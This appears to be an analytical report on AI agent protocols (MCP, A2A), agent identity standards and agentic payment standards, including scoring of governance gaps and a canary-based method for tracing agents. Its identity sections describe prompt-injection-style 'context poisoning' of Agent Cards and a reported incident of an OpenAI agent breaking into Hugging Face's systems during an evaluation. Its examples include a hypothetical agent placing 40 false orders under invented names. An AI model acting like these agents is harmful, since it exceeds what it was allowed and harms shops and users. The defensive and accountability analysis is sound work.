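The client first requests a list of tools, and the server must return those currently available. Each tool has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which formally specifies the inputs the tool accepts. The model picks a tool based on the descriptions, and the client sends the call. The server returns either a result or an error message that the model can use to correct its request.

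Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the revision of 28 July 2026, says that a person SHOULD always be able to refuse a tool call. It also says applications should show users which tools the model can reach and ask them to confirm sensitive actions. These are only recommendations, so a developer can let a model order reports unattended and still comply. Servers face stricter rules and must check inputs, control access, limit how often clients call a tool and sanitize what they send back. Clients must distrust a tool's annotations, which are hints about how it behaves, unless they trust the server, and the developer has to decide which servers to trust.

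A server may also publish a schema for its results, which it must then follow. Such a schema could require a report to have a title, a date and at least 5,000 characters of text. It could not require the figures to be right, so a worthless report could still pass.

Some calls need an answer from the user partway through. MCP handles this with elicitation, a feature that clients can choose to support. Under Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026), the seller's server might respond to an order by asking which year the report should cover. The client must make clear which server is asking, let the user review and change the answer before sending it, and offer a way to decline or cancel. The client then resends the original call with the answer attached.

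Körbächer (2026) explains in *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* that until July 2026, the server could send its question while the first call stayed open. Each request is now independent, so the server can give the client a block of data that records the state of the exchange, which the client returns with its answer. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* requires the client to return this block unchanged and the server to treat it as possibly forged. The server also must not assume that the client will answer.

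A server must not request passwords or card details in a form, and has to send the user to a web page instead. If the user accepts, the client reports only that the user agreed to open the page. The client then repeats the original call to check whether the payment went through.

Elicitation can give people control over spending. In the July release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026), Inian Parameshwaran of the database company Supabase said the new design would let its tools confirm the cost of a project with the user before creating it. But the server decides whether to ask. Although Supabase has a reputation to protect, a seller who plans to overcharge has an incentive not to ask. Confirmation by the client would protect the buyer from such a seller, but MCP only recommends it.

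The July revision also removed sessions, the protocol's built-in way of linking one call to the next. Under Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), servers that need continuity should issue an identifier, which the model passes back with later calls. The specification gives the example of a shopping basket and suggests that the tool's description state how long a basket lasts, such as 24 hours. A model may treat this as a promise, but the protocol imposes no consequence on a server that empties the basket after one hour.

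### Five things neither protocol defines

Both protocols can carry any sentence. The seller's agent could write "I will return your $7 if the figures are wrong", and a capable model would understand it. But neither protocol's core has a message type for a promise, so another program would have to interpret prose to tell that the seller has made one or to check whether the seller kept it. FIPA's "propose" label at least let a receiver recognize a proposal without reading the content.

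A binding offer needs a price, an expiry date and an agreed way to accept. An A2A message can contain all of these as text or data, but its core format has no standard fields for them. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every American state has adopted, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviews it, so a court might well treat an ordinary A2A message as an offer. This helps little with small sums, because nobody will sue over $7. An escrow service could have a language model read the messages and decide who gets the money, but then the buyer and seller would depend on that model's judgement.

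A2A offers a partial substitute for conditional promises, but it favours the seller. The seller's agent can hold the task at "input required" until the buyer shows proof of payment. A2A's core has no equivalent step for a buyer who wants payment to go through only when a satisfactory report arrives, because the seller's agent, as the remote agent, controls the state of the task.

Either party can easily sanction the other by refusing to deal with it again, and A2A has a state for a rejected task. That is enough for the weekly buyer in the earlier example, but not for the next buyer, who hasn't heard what happened. Neither protocol's core defines a complaint or specifies who would receive one. ERC-8004, a draft standard for public ratings on the Ethereum blockchain, is a separate attempt to fill this gap.

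Both protocols handle group decisions poorly because each exchange runs between one client and one server. Ten buyers who want to share a report could each send their preferred subject to a single agent. That agent would have to devise its own ballot, deadline and rule for counting votes, and the buyers would have to trust its count.

### What extensions could add

A2A's designers expected some users to need more than the core protocol. According to A2A Protocol's *Extensions in A2A*, anyone can publish an extension, which can add new data, requirements, operations or task states. The remote agent lists the extensions it supports on its Agent Card, and the client names the ones it wants to use in each request. Aion's *What are extensions* describes two modest types, one that only adds information to the card and one that tightens the rules for existing messages and tasks.

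An escrow extension for the report trade could add "delivered", "accepted" and "disputed" as task states, and a field naming the escrow holder, without changing the core protocol. But the extension would help only where both sides adopt it, and A2A gives the seller more power than the buyer to require it. The seller can mark an extension as required, and its agent must then refuse any client that doesn't support it. If the seller's card doesn't list the extension, the buyer can go elsewhere, but that puts pressure on the seller only if enough other sellers offer escrow.

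Existing extensions mostly serve other purposes. Google's *A2A Extensions* describes one from the communications company Twilio that publishes how quickly an agent responds, so that a voice system can choose a fast agent. It describes another from Identity Machines that checks who is calling before an agent delegates work. A2UI uses an extension to send parts of a user interface. Google's payment protocol AP2, which also works as an A2A extension, comes closest to the missing functions. It records what a buyer has authorized an agent to purchase, so it deals more with permission to pay than with the seller's duty to deliver.

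None of these defines a complaint procedure or a vote. Someone may have written an extension that does, since writing one requires no approval, but it would be of little use in an open market until many buyers and sellers adopted it.

### Kang and Diponegoro's scores

In *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, Kang and Diponegoro (2026) systematically examined whether the protocols that existed as of June 2026 let a group of agents govern itself. They covered MCP, A2A, IBM's Agent Communication Protocol, ERC-8004, and the Agent Network Protocol, which routes messages between agents without a central registry. They judged each protocol on six dimensions drawn from political theory, parliamentary procedure, research on software agents, and rules for business.

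| Dimension | What a protocol must define | Protocols with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | How agents join a group, leave it and receive roles | A2A, Agent Communication Protocol, ERC-8004 |
| Deliberation | How agents take turns, challenge claims and respond | Agent Communication Protocol |
| Voting | How a group combines preferences, with a quorum and rounds | None |
| Dissent preservation | How minority views stay in the final record | None |
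| Human escalation | When and how a decision passes to a person | None |
| Audit and replay | A tamper-evident log from which others can reconstruct a decision | MCP, ERC-8004 |

A protocol received 2 points for a dimension if its specification met the full definition, 1 if it met part of it and 0 if it contained nothing relevant. The maximum total was 12. IBM's protocol and ERC-8004 each got a total of 2, MCP and A2A each got 1, and the Agent Network Protocol got 0. No protocol received full marks on any dimension, and 24 of the 30 individual scores were zero.

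Kang and Diponegoro counted only what a specification itself defines, because almost any protocol can carry messages that mean something to software built on top of it. In their example, five agents must decide whether a company's planned software meets its compliance rules. A moderator admits a security reviewer as sceptic, the reviewer challenges a claim, and the agents cast votes that stay sealed until all have voted. If their average confidence is below 0.6, the decision goes to a named executive. A2A could deliver all these messages, but it has no rules for keeping the votes sealed or determining when the executive should take over.

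The six dimensions come from theories of collective decision-making and match only part of what Dafoe and colleagues wanted. They cover collective choice, and human escalation and audit overlap with the oversight that Chan and colleagues added, but they leave out commitment devices and redress. Kang and Diponegoro treat reputation as a precondition for governance, assign payments and incentives to another layer, and include norm enforcement under deliberation and voting. A protocol with perfect escrow and honest ratings could therefore score 0. A protocol that scored 12 would let agents debate whether the seller cheated, vote on it and record the dissenters, but it would give no way to recover the $7.

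Kang and Diponegoro took membership, roles, decision procedures and transparency from the work of Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries and irrigation systems. They did not make either sanctions or dispute settlement a separate dimension, although Ostrom's principles for lasting institutions include sanctions that rise with repeated offences and cheap ways to settle disputes.

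Several scores are also debatable on the paper's own terms. MCP got 0 for human escalation, although its elicitation feature can put a question to a person. A mechanism without rules for when to use it seems to merit partial credit, but the paper gives none because asking a user for input is not the same as handing over a group's decision. A2A's "input required" state has a weaker case for partial credit, since the client that answers may be another agent.

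The scores for audit are harder to defend. MCP earned its only point for keeping session state and returning structured results, while A2A got 0 despite its task IDs, states and message history. About a month after the assessment, MCP dropped sessions. The scores for membership have a similar problem, because A2A earned a point for Agent Cards, which show that an agent exists, while the Agent Network Protocol earned nothing for identifiers that show much the same thing. With every doubtful point, A2A would score 3 out of 12 and MCP would score 2. Without any of them, both would score 0. Either way, the protocols fall far short of supporting collective decisions.

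Kang and Diponegoro's abstract lists only voting and dissent as absent from all five protocols, but the body and the scores show that human escalation is absent too. They also place Google's transfer of A2A to the Linux Foundation in 2026, but the foundation announced it in June 2025. They credit A2A's extension mechanism to version 1.0.1 of May 2026, although A2A Protocol's *Extensions* described it in July 2025. The earlier date strengthens their finding that nobody had proposed a governance extension in more than six months, because developers had had nearly a year to do so.

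Their account of IBM's protocol is the least reliable part. They say it has negotiation messages such as "propose", "accept", "reject" and "counter", in the tradition of FIPA. But IBM's team presented it mainly as a web interface for starting an agent's work and exchanging messages made of typed parts, which is much closer to A2A. If the specification doesn't define those negotiation messages, the protocol loses its point for deliberation and its score falls to 1. This matters little now that IBM has merged the project into A2A.

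Kang works for DoiT International, a cloud consultancy, and such firms can earn money by supplying what the standards lack. The authors used Anthropic's Claude to help search the literature and structure the draft, but say they classified the protocols themselves. Neither fact matters much for the scores, because readers can check them against public documents. The authors expected the gap to narrow within 6 to 12 months, mainly through A2A extensions. MCP's July revision, released soon afterwards, added none of the six functions.

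### Should a messaging standard do more?

A defender of MCP and A2A could accept nearly all of this but deny that it is a criticism. Email has no rules for contracts, yet people negotiate contracts by email. On this view, a messaging standard should only deliver messages reliably and leave governance to a layer above. Kang and Diponegoro partly agree, since they conclude that the missing piece is a separate layer rather than a feature of the existing protocols.

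Jerome Saltzer, David Reed and David Clark made the classic argument for thin standards in the early 1980s. They observed that a network cannot guarantee that a file arrives intact, because errors can also occur inside the computers at each end. Those computers have to check the file anyway, so the network can stay simple. Report quality is similar because the buyer, or an expert the buyer trusts, has to judge it whatever the message format.

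Different trades also need different rules. Arbitration is too expensive for a ten-cent data lookup, while a hospital buying a diagnosis would need far more than escrow. If A2A required one procedure for every trade, many companies would ignore it, and agents might never share a common way to communicate. MCP's maintainers have moved toward a smaller protocol. In July they moved long-running tasks from the core to an extension and marked for removal a feature that let servers use the client's model.

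This is a good defence of the companies' design, but it also means neither protocol is a cooperative institution by itself. Email works for business because courts, banks and professional reputations already exist around it. Agents trading small sums across borders can rely on these much less. The argument for a thin standard therefore depends on someone building the upper layer and enough agents using it. The secure version of the Border Gateway Protocol was such an addition, and networks were slow to adopt it.

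A thin core can still make the upper layer easier or harder to build. A2A could define a state that records whether the client accepts or disputes the result, while leaving all judgement of quality to others. Escrow services and rating systems could then respond to the same signal. Without a shared signal, each marketplace will probably invent its own, and a seller's agent that trades on ten marketplaces may need to handle ten formats for the same complaint, such as a buyer reporting a blank file. MCP began as a way to spare developers that kind of duplication.

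## What the identity standards prove

Escrow services, rating systems and courts can act against a cheat only if they can tell who it is. The phrase "agent identity" makes this sound like one problem, but it covers four separate claims. When a seller's agent promises the $7 report by Friday, the buyer may want evidence of each:

- Key control: the holder of a particular cryptographic key sent this message.
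- Key ownership: the key belongs to a particular web domain or company.
- Authority: the agent may act for a particular person or company.
- Responsibility: a named party will answer for any harm the agent does.

One claim can be true while another is false. For example, a thief may control a company's key, and an agent may have its user's full permission and still cause a loss that nobody has agreed to cover.

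Most evidence of identity online comes from digital signatures and access tokens. A digital signature uses a pair of long numbers called keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute a signature from the message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result. If someone changes "Friday" to "Monday" in the signed message, the check fails. A valid signature therefore shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this message, but not who that was, since anyone can generate a new pair of keys in under a second.

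An access token works like a hotel key card. When a user approves an app's request for access, a server the user trusts issues a string of characters that gives access to certain resources for a limited time. The app presents this token with each request, so the user never has to give the app a password. Like most key cards, an ordinary token works for whoever holds it.

### Signed Agent Cards

An Agent Card contains the address where a buyer's agent sends its orders, so attackers have a reason to forge one. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes two attacks that the security company Palo Alto Networks identified. In shadowing, the attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address. In context poisoning, the attacker hides instructions in the card's descriptions, which the buyer's model then reads.

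A signature helps against shadowing. The seller's software puts the card into a standard form with a fixed order of fields, because the same data in another order would fail the check. It then signs the result and attaches the signature, the key's name and, usually, a web address where buyers can fetch the public key. The buyer's software rebuilds the standard form, fetches the public key and checks the signature.

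An attacker can pass this check by signing the altered card with a new key and giving the address of a website that lists that key. To catch the forgery, the buyer must already know which keys or domains to accept, and *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a vendor's guide, leaves that policy to whoever runs the buyer's software. Ghumare writes, "Signing fixes card integrity. It does not fix identity". A signature also doesn't help against context poisoning if the seller who signed the card wrote the hidden instructions.

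Signing is also optional. AG2's *Card Signing*, the documentation of a toolkit for building agents, describes signing a card and checking its signature as separate features, each of which developers must turn on. A buyer who fetches the card from the seller's website already has some protection, because the A2A Protocol recommends that clients check the site's security certificate, which shows they have reached the right domain. The signature is most useful when the card comes from somewhere else, such as a directory.

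It covers only the card, however, not the messages that follow. A secure connection lets the buyer's agent know which domain sent a refund promise, but it leaves no record that would convince an arbitrator, because the buyer could have invented the log. The seller would have to sign the promise to create such a record, and A2A's core does not require that.

### Permission to use a server

MCP's authorization rules deal mainly with authority. They build on OAuth, the system behind buttons that let one website use an account on another. Suppose an assistant needs a company's files to prepare an order. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the file server rejects the first request and identifies the authorization server to use. The assistant opens a browser, where the user logs in and approves specific access, such as reading files but not changing them. The authorization server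 then issues a token, which the assistant must attach to every request.

Each token is valid for one MCP server. That server must reject tokens meant for other servers and must not pass on the tokens it receives from callers. Without these rules, a dishonest seller could take a token it received from a buyer's assistant and use it to access the buyer's files. Stolen tokens are still a danger because, as Model Context Protocol (2026) warns, requests made with them look legitimate.

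The rules have also moved towards identifying the app. Model Context Protocol (2025) still let authorization servers accept an app that registered itself on the spot. The 2026 revision keeps this method only for older systems. The preferred identifier is now a web address, which ties the app to a domain.

A token shows that a user granted an app certain permissions, but not what the user wanted done with them. If the user allowed an assistant to change files, the token is still valid when the assistant deletes a contract by mistake. Some programs get tokens on their own behalf, with no user involved. MCP servers also don't have to use this authorization scheme.

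### Signed web requests

Many agents use ordinary websites, which support neither A2A nor MCP. Web Bot Auth lets these agents sign their requests. Engineers at Cloudflare and Google drafted it, and a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) took it up in 2025. The agent's operator publishes public keys at a standard address on its own domain. Each request includes a signature, an expiry time and the name of the key, and usually the location of the keys. The website fetches the public key and checks the signature.

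This establishes key control and key ownership, because only someone who controls the domain can publish keys there. OpenAI signs requests from its ChatGPT agent this way, so a shop can tell the real agent from a program impersonating it. But the shop learns only that OpenAI operates the agent, not which user sent it or what that user approved. The signature also need only cover the name of the website. Unless the operator extends it to the contents of an order, it is poor evidence of what the agent ordered.

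Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, adapts the same kind of signature to shopping. Visa vets agent operators and makes their public keys available to merchants. The signature covers the merchant's site and the page, and includes a single-use number so nobody can replay it. A label shows whether the agent is browsing or ready to pay. The agent can add signed information that helps the merchant recognize a returning customer, along with payment details. Recognizing the customer is weaker evidence than a record of what the customer approved, which the mandates in Google's AP2 are meant to provide.

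| Standard | Key control | Key ownership | Authority | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed Agent Card | Yes, for the card | Only if the buyer already trusts the key or its domain | No | No |
| MCP authorization | No, because a token works for whoever holds it | Ties the app to a domain if its identifier is a web address | Yes, from a user to an app, for one server | No |
| Web Bot Auth | Yes, for the signed parts of a request | Yes, a domain | No | No |
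| Trusted Agent Protocol | Yes, for the signed parts of a request | Yes, an operator that Visa has vetted | Partly, by linking the request to a customer | No, though Visa knows the operator |

Requiring proof of a domain raises the price of a new name, which in the report trade had to reach $4 to deter a cheat. Many domains cost around $10 a year, enough to deter a seller who needs a new one after every fraud. But a seller who can cheat three buyers before its reputation falls saves $12 of work, more than the domain costs. The identity registry of ERC-8004 has the same weakness if registration is cheap. Visa's vetting probably makes a new name much more expensive, but it also lets Visa decide who may enter.

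### Three agents and a $2,000 loss

Suppose the buyer's agent orders the $7 report, and the seller's agent hires a third agent, run by a data collector, to find out what an online shop charges for delivery. The shop shows delivery prices only at the end of an order, so the collector's agent places 40 orders under invented names and fails to cancel them. The shop ships 40 parcels, loses $50 on each, and wants its $2,000 back.

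If the collector uses Web Bot Auth, the shop can verify that the requests came from the collector's domain. If the shop makes customers log in, it can also identify the account. Without either, the shop sees only an internet address and 40 false names.

The shop cannot reliably trace the price check past the collector. The A2A Protocol requires the collector's server to authenticate whoever sends it work, so the collector's logs should show that the seller's agent ordered the check, and the seller's logs should likewise identify the buyer. But the shop can see neither set of logs, and A2A's core does not require the collector to reveal for whom it is working. MCP's ban on passing tokens along protects the buyer's accounts, but it also means that each server in a chain sees a new token that need not identify the buyer. Chan and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that an OAuth token cannot link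 the activity of sub-agents to the agent that created them.

Token exchange, an OAuth standard from 2020, could carry more of this history. It allows a token to name the current agent and, nested inside, the agents that acted before it. The earlier names are for information only, and servers should not use them to decide on access. MCP's authorization rules don't list token exchange among the standards they build on. It also needs an authorization server that all the parties trust. One company can arrange that easily, but it is hard for a buyer, a seller, a collector and a shop that have never dealt with one another.

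A2A lets agents ask permission up the chain. If the collector's agent needs approval, it can pause its task and ask the seller's agent, which can pause its own task and ask the buyer's. The A2A Protocol warns that credentials sent back by the same route can be visible to every agent along it, and recommends sending them directly to the agent that first asked. Asking permission could have prevented the loss, but only if the collector's agent had recognized that placing 40 false orders needed approval.

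Even if every company opened its logs, the shop would still not know who owed it $2,000. The buyer asked for a report, the seller asked for prices, and the collector may say that its model misunderstood the job. Contracts or courts would have to decide who pays, because none of the four standards contains a promise to pay for harm.

### Tracing an agent through its model

The shop may not even be able to identify the collector. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) explain that a victim sees what an agent did but not who runs it. The company that hosts the agent's language model has logs tied to customer accounts but cannot tell which session caused the harm. When an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in 2026, Hugging Face detected the attack and OpenAI separately noticed odd activity in one of its evaluations. No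 one established where the attack came from until the two investigations were connected. Chocron and colleagues accept that investigators can trace single incidents with existing methods, but argue that these methods are too slow for the number of incidents agents could cause.

In the proposed solution, an authorized body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, plants a marker, called a canary, in something the agent will read, and notes the time. It then asks model companies to search their logs for the marker within a short period. The victim never sees the logs. A company that finds the marker can warn or suspend the customer, or release the customer's name under legal process.

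The simplest marker is an unusual string, such as a reference code. Chocron and colleagues also count any string the agent read that is unique within the search period. The shop's own order numbers might therefore serve as markers after the event, if the collector's agent passed them to its model and the model company kept the logs.

An operator who wants to hide can reword everything before the model sees it, which destroys such strings. For these cases the researchers use features of meaning or style, such as a caller's mood or the layout of a web page. A single feature is too common to identify anyone, so the authority secretly picks a combination. The conversation test had 30 possible features, which gives 142,506 combinations of five. A session counted as a match if at least three of the chosen five appeared in it.

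Chocron and colleagues tested this on synthetic chats, on real web pages, and on a hacking agent that attempted 15 custom-made security challenges. Plain reference codes worked almost perfectly against operators who made no effort to hide. The results for combinations of five features were more mixed:

| Setting | Found, no evasion | Found after general rewording | Found after rewriting that targets the listed features | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
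|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking agent | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

The operator in the fourth column knows the full list of features but not which five the authority picked. In conversations, where scams take place, that operator still escapes four times out of five. The researchers argue that evasion hurts the operator because it removes information the agent needs. In a separate conversation test with nine features, targeted rewriting removed 28% of the names and 27% of the numbers in messages. That would hurt a scammer, though perhaps not enough to make the scam unprofitable. An operator who instead discarded every suspicious conversation would also lose 84% of the innocent ones, which is a more convincing deterrent.

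False matches limit how far anyone can rely on the result. If 10,000 conversations were active in the search period, an error rate of 1.5% would produce about 150 wrong matches alongside the right one. A stricter setting that requires at least six of nine features to appear cuts the wrong matches to about 20 but misses a fifth of the marked conversations. Planting a second, independent set of features could narrow the list further. Chocron and colleagues therefore describe the output as a ranked list for investigators to review. If a company suspended every customer on it, most of those customers would be innocent.

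The evidence also comes from a laboratory. No model company searched its real logs, and the false-match rate for the hacking agent is based on only 150 unmarked sessions. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect. The method fails if the operator runs a model on its own computers. Even when it works, it identifies only an account. It could lead the shop to the collector, but not to the seller or the buyer, and the collector may have opened the account under a false name.

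### Binding an agent and certifying its conduct

The 2025 proposals for agent infrastructure would have someone establish identity before any harm occurs, whereas tracing starts afterward. Chan and colleagues compare identity binding to a car's license plate and the registry behind it. Signed cards and web requests serve as the plate, but outside programs like Visa's, no registry reliably leads to a person or company. NIST, the American standards agency, has begun work on agent identity.

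Chan and colleagues also wanted certificates about an agent's conduct, such as how closely people supervise it or whether it deletes confidential data after a job. A signed Agent Card can carry such statements, but the signature shows only that the seller made them. An independent auditor would have to check them, which may be impossible for some. Nobody can yet guarantee that an agent will never break a given rule, and a certificate can become outdated as the agent keeps running.

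It is also hard to match a certificate to the running copy of an agent. A seller could have a careful, expensive agent certified and then let a cheaper one answer customers. The seller's key would sign for both, so the buyer would see no difference. Chan and colleagues leave this problem open.

### The case against compulsory identity

If every agent had to reveal its owner, people would lose much of the anonymity they now have online. This might affect an employee who uses an agent to ask a lawyer about reporting fraud at work, or a patient who uses one to compare clinics. Chan and colleagues point out that agent identifiers also create another risk, because an attacker who obtains the activity logs could pick out valuable targets and plant malicious instructions on the sites their agents visit.

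IETF's *Agent-SD-JWT* (2026), an individual's draft rather than an adopted standard, objects that Agent Cards reveal all of an agent's capabilities to anyone who looks. It proposes selective disclosure instead. An issuer signs a scrambled fingerprint of each fact about an agent, the agent reveals only the facts a partner needs, and the partner checks those facts against the signed fingerprints. A seller could then show that its agent writes market reports without revealing that the agent also handles medical records.

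The more general reply is the trusted intermediary that Chan and colleagues suggested. It would release a name only on lawful demand, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations. Web Bot Auth already allows something similar. A shop sees OpenAI's signature and not the user's name, but OpenAI can probably link the request to an account if a court orders it to. The tracing method of Chocron and colleagues also leaves identities with the model company and requires no advance registration.

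This protects users from the shops and agents they deal with, but not from the intermediary or from a government that can compel it. A whistleblower who fears the state gains little from a promise to disclose identities only on lawful demand, since the state decides what is lawful. Chan and colleagues conclude that identity binding may not suit every use of agents. A reasonable compromise would be to require it for agents that can cause a large loss, such as by placing orders on credit, but not for agents that only read public pages.

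Lawful demand is also too slow and expensive for small disputes. The shop might go to court over $2,000, but a buyer who lost $7 would not. An intermediary could still help that buyer without naming anyone by limiting each seller to one identifier per marketplace, as Friedman and Resnick proposed.

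## What the payment standards enforce

A buyer who can name the company that kept its $7 still needs a way to get the money back. Three payment standards for agents appeared in 2025. Google's AP2 records what a user authorized an agent to buy. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI developed with the payments company Stripe, lets an assistant such as ChatGPT give a shop a limited payment token. x402, which began at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, puts payment inside an ordinary web request.

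Sales contracts, consumer laws and card-network rules may also protect buyers, but the specifications leave them out. A buyer may therefore be able to reverse a purchase even when the payment standard has no refund procedure.

### What a signed mandate proves

AP2 divides a purchase among five roles. In the report trade, the buyer's agent is the shopping agent, the seller is the merchant, and a payment processor handles the merchant's payments. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, holds the user's payment details. The fifth role is the trusted surface, the screen where the user approves a purchase. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* bars language models from running that screen and requires ordinary, predictable code for every check, because its designers consider the shopping agent a possible attacker.

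If the user is present, the purchase has five steps:

1. The seller signs a checkout, which lists the goods and the price, and sends it to the buyer's agent.
2. The agent prepares a Checkout Mandate, which permits it to buy those goods, and a Payment Mandate, which permits it to pay for them. Both contain a digital fingerprint of the checkout, so neither works if someone changes the price.
3. The user reads and signs both mandates on the trusted surface.
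4. The credential provider checks the Payment Mandate and gives the agent a payment credential.
5. The seller compares the Checkout Mandate with the checkout it signed, collects the $7 through its processor and returns a receipt. The processor issues a second receipt for the payment.

A user who will be away signs open mandates instead, which set limits. According to Eco, a stablecoin company, the limits on payment can include a budget, approved sellers, a range of dates and a maximum number of purchases. The agent then picks a report and signs the final mandates with its own key. The seller and the credential provider check those mandates against the limits.

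Suppose the user allows up to $10 for a market report from any of three sellers, and the agent buys last year's edition for $7. The purchase is within every limit, so every check succeeds. The user could have prevented the mistake only by also setting a limit on the year. AP2 lets developers define new kinds of limit, but each needs an exact rule that a program can apply, and no such rule exists for "a report worth reading". The mandates would prove that the agent had permission to make the purchase, which would probably make it harder for the user to recover the money.

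One of AP2's safeguards works only if the agent obeys it. To stop an agent from making several purchases under one open mandate, AP2 forbids it to present a second purchase until it receives a rejection of the first. A hijacked agent could ignore this rule. A credential provider that handles both payments might notice the second one, but two different sellers would not, because each sees only one valid mandate.

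AP2 requires the seller to sign a checkout describing what it offers, whereas A2A's core requires no signed promises. If the checkout describes a 2026 report for delivery by Friday, the buyer can show that document to an arbitrator. However, AP2 leaves the contents of the checkout to other standards, so the checkout may not include a delivery date. The seller's receipt confirms only that the seller accepted or rejected the mandate. The documents can therefore be complete and valid even if the seller takes the $7 and sends nothing.

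AP2 specifies how to check those documents in a dispute but puts resolving the dispute "outside the scope". The aim stated in its principles is evidence that "helps payment networks establish accountability and liability". According to Agentic Payment Research's *Protocol Deep Dive*, a secondary account, an earlier AP2 specification had an illustrative table of who would be liable in cases such as an agent's wrong choice or a merchant's failure to deliver. Version 0.2 has no such table.

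The loss therefore depends on the method of payment, which AP2 leaves open. PayPal explains that mandates give card issuers more information "without altering network flows", so a card purchase keeps the card network's usual dispute procedure. A buyer who pays in digital currency may have no such procedure. PayPal also promises merchants "dispute-grade evidence", which should help an honest seller whose customer falsely denies placing an order. That evidence is less useful to a buyer who received a worthless report, because nobody disputes that the buyer agreed to pay.

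### The card network behind a ChatGPT purchase

Stripe and OpenAI released the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025 together with Instant Checkout, a feature for buying things inside ChatGPT. The user chooses the report and a saved card. As OpenAI's *Key concepts* explains, OpenAI then prepares a one-time payment request with a maximum charge and expiry time based on the user's selection. The request goes to the seller's payment processor, which returns a token. OpenAI passes the token to the seller, who uses it to charge the card.

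The user signs no mandate in these steps, so the main proof of consent is OpenAI's record of what the user selected. A thief or a faulty program can't use the token to take more than $7. But the token doesn't ensure delivery, since the seller can charge the full amount and send an empty file.

OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* leaves refunds and chargebacks to the seller and its processor. The seller is the merchant of record, the business that legally makes the sale and whose name appears on the card statement. According to OpenAI's *Agentic commerce in production*, the seller sends a message when a refund's status changes so that ChatGPT can update the order, but this message cannot trigger a refund. xpay's *ACP*, a vendor's guide, also lists refunds and disputes as absent from the protocol. The list seems partly out of date, because it also includes product catalogs, which Stripe's *Agentic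 Commerce Protocol* counts among the standard's functions.

Chargebacks come from card networks, an older institution built for people. In the United States, a 1974 law lets credit card holders dispute charges for goods that never arrived. The cardholder complains to the bank that issued the card, and the bank can take the money back through the card network. The seller may contest this with evidence such as a delivery record, and the network can make a final decision if the cardholder's bank and the seller's bank still disagree. A seller with too many disputes can lose the ability to take cards, and opening a new account usually requires identity documents, which makes a bad reputation hard to escape.

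They also make cheating expensive. Processors often charge the seller for each dispute, and a typical fee is $15. In the report trade, a seller who delivers nothing keeps $7 if the buyer doesn't complain and loses $15 if the buyer disputes the charge and wins. If a share d of cheated buyers dispute and win, cheating earns 7 − 22d dollars on average, against $3 for honest work. Honest work therefore earns at least as much as cheating if d is at least 4/22, or about 18%. Without the fee, d would have to be at least about 57%.

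Agents could weaken this protection because it depends on the buyer noticing that nothing arrived. Someone whose agent makes four hundred small purchases a month may never look at most of them. The agent could check each delivery and dispute the failures itself, but a faulty agent or a dishonest user could also dispute hundreds of satisfactory deliveries with almost no effort.

The rules protect the user less when the agent chooses badly. American law limits a cardholder's loss to $50 if a thief uses the card. But if ChatGPT suggests the wrong report and the user confirms the order, the seller has delivered what the user ordered, so the user would probably bear the loss unless the seller's terms allow returns or OpenAI offers compensation.

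Eco reports that OpenAI retired Instant Checkout, the product that introduced the Agentic Commerce Protocol, in March 2026, after only about a dozen merchants on the shopping platform Shopify had used it. Eco also reports that development of the protocol continued, with a new version on 17 April. Stripe now also names Meta as one of the protocol's creators. According to the protocol's site, sellers can choose which agents to accept purchases from, while each AI platform decides which sellers to include. An honest new seller therefore needs the platform's approval as well as a working checkout.

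### Paying first with x402

x402 takes its name from a web status code, "402 Payment Required", which lay almost unused for decades. The buyer's agent requests the report. Under the x402 specification, the seller's server replies with a price, a currency, an address to pay and a time limit. The usual currency is USDC, a digital coin that its issuer redeems for one dollar. Since the protocol counts USDC in millionths, a $7 price appears as 7,000,000. The agent signs an authorization that fixes the payer, the recipient, the amount, the expiry time and a number that works only once. It then repeats the request with the authorization attached.

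The server can hand the rest to a facilitator, a service that deals with the blockchain on its behalf. The facilitator checks the signature, the amount and the expiry time, confirms that the buyer has enough money, and submits the transfer. It never holds the $7, as Cloudflare explains, so it can't act as an escrow holder.

The transfer takes about a second. Coinbase warns that nobody can reverse a payment in the protocol's two main schemes, which "puts the burden on buyers to choose who they pay". A refund is a new transfer that the seller chooses to make. In the report trade, the seller is as tempted to cheat as it was with no standard. If the agent pays for the wrong report, the buyer bears that loss too.

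A buyer is at less risk from an honest seller whose server fails than from a dishonest seller. During the public review of A1igator's *Add authCapture scheme specification* (2026), a proposal for refundable x402 payments, one reviewer argued that the existing "exact" scheme already guarantees that the buyer pays nothing if the server fails. That is true if the seller's software checks the authorization, then prepares the report before collecting the money. But a dishonest seller can collect as soon as it has the signed authorization. It can also return a blank file with a success code.

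The other main scheme, "upto", suits work whose cost is unknown in advance. The buyer authorizes a maximum and the seller charges for actual use. If the maximum is $10 and the work came to $7, the seller can still charge $10, and x402 has no independent meter that would reveal the overcharge.

Coinbase's buyer software can cap each payment and total spending over a period, and restrict which sellers an agent may pay. A $50 cap would limit the buyer's loss to seven bad reports, but it wouldn't make the sellers more honest. Coinbase also advises buyers to treat the Bazaar, its directory of x402 services, as a catalog, not an endorsement. A service gets listed by completing one paid request, regardless of what it sent back.

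An optional x402 extension lets the server sign its offer and a receipt. The documentation describes these as evidence that clients can use for "reputation, auditing, or dispute resolution". Coinbase's development kit leaves the extension off by default. Even when it is on, the buyer has proof of what the seller promised, but x402 has no procedure for submitting a complaint.

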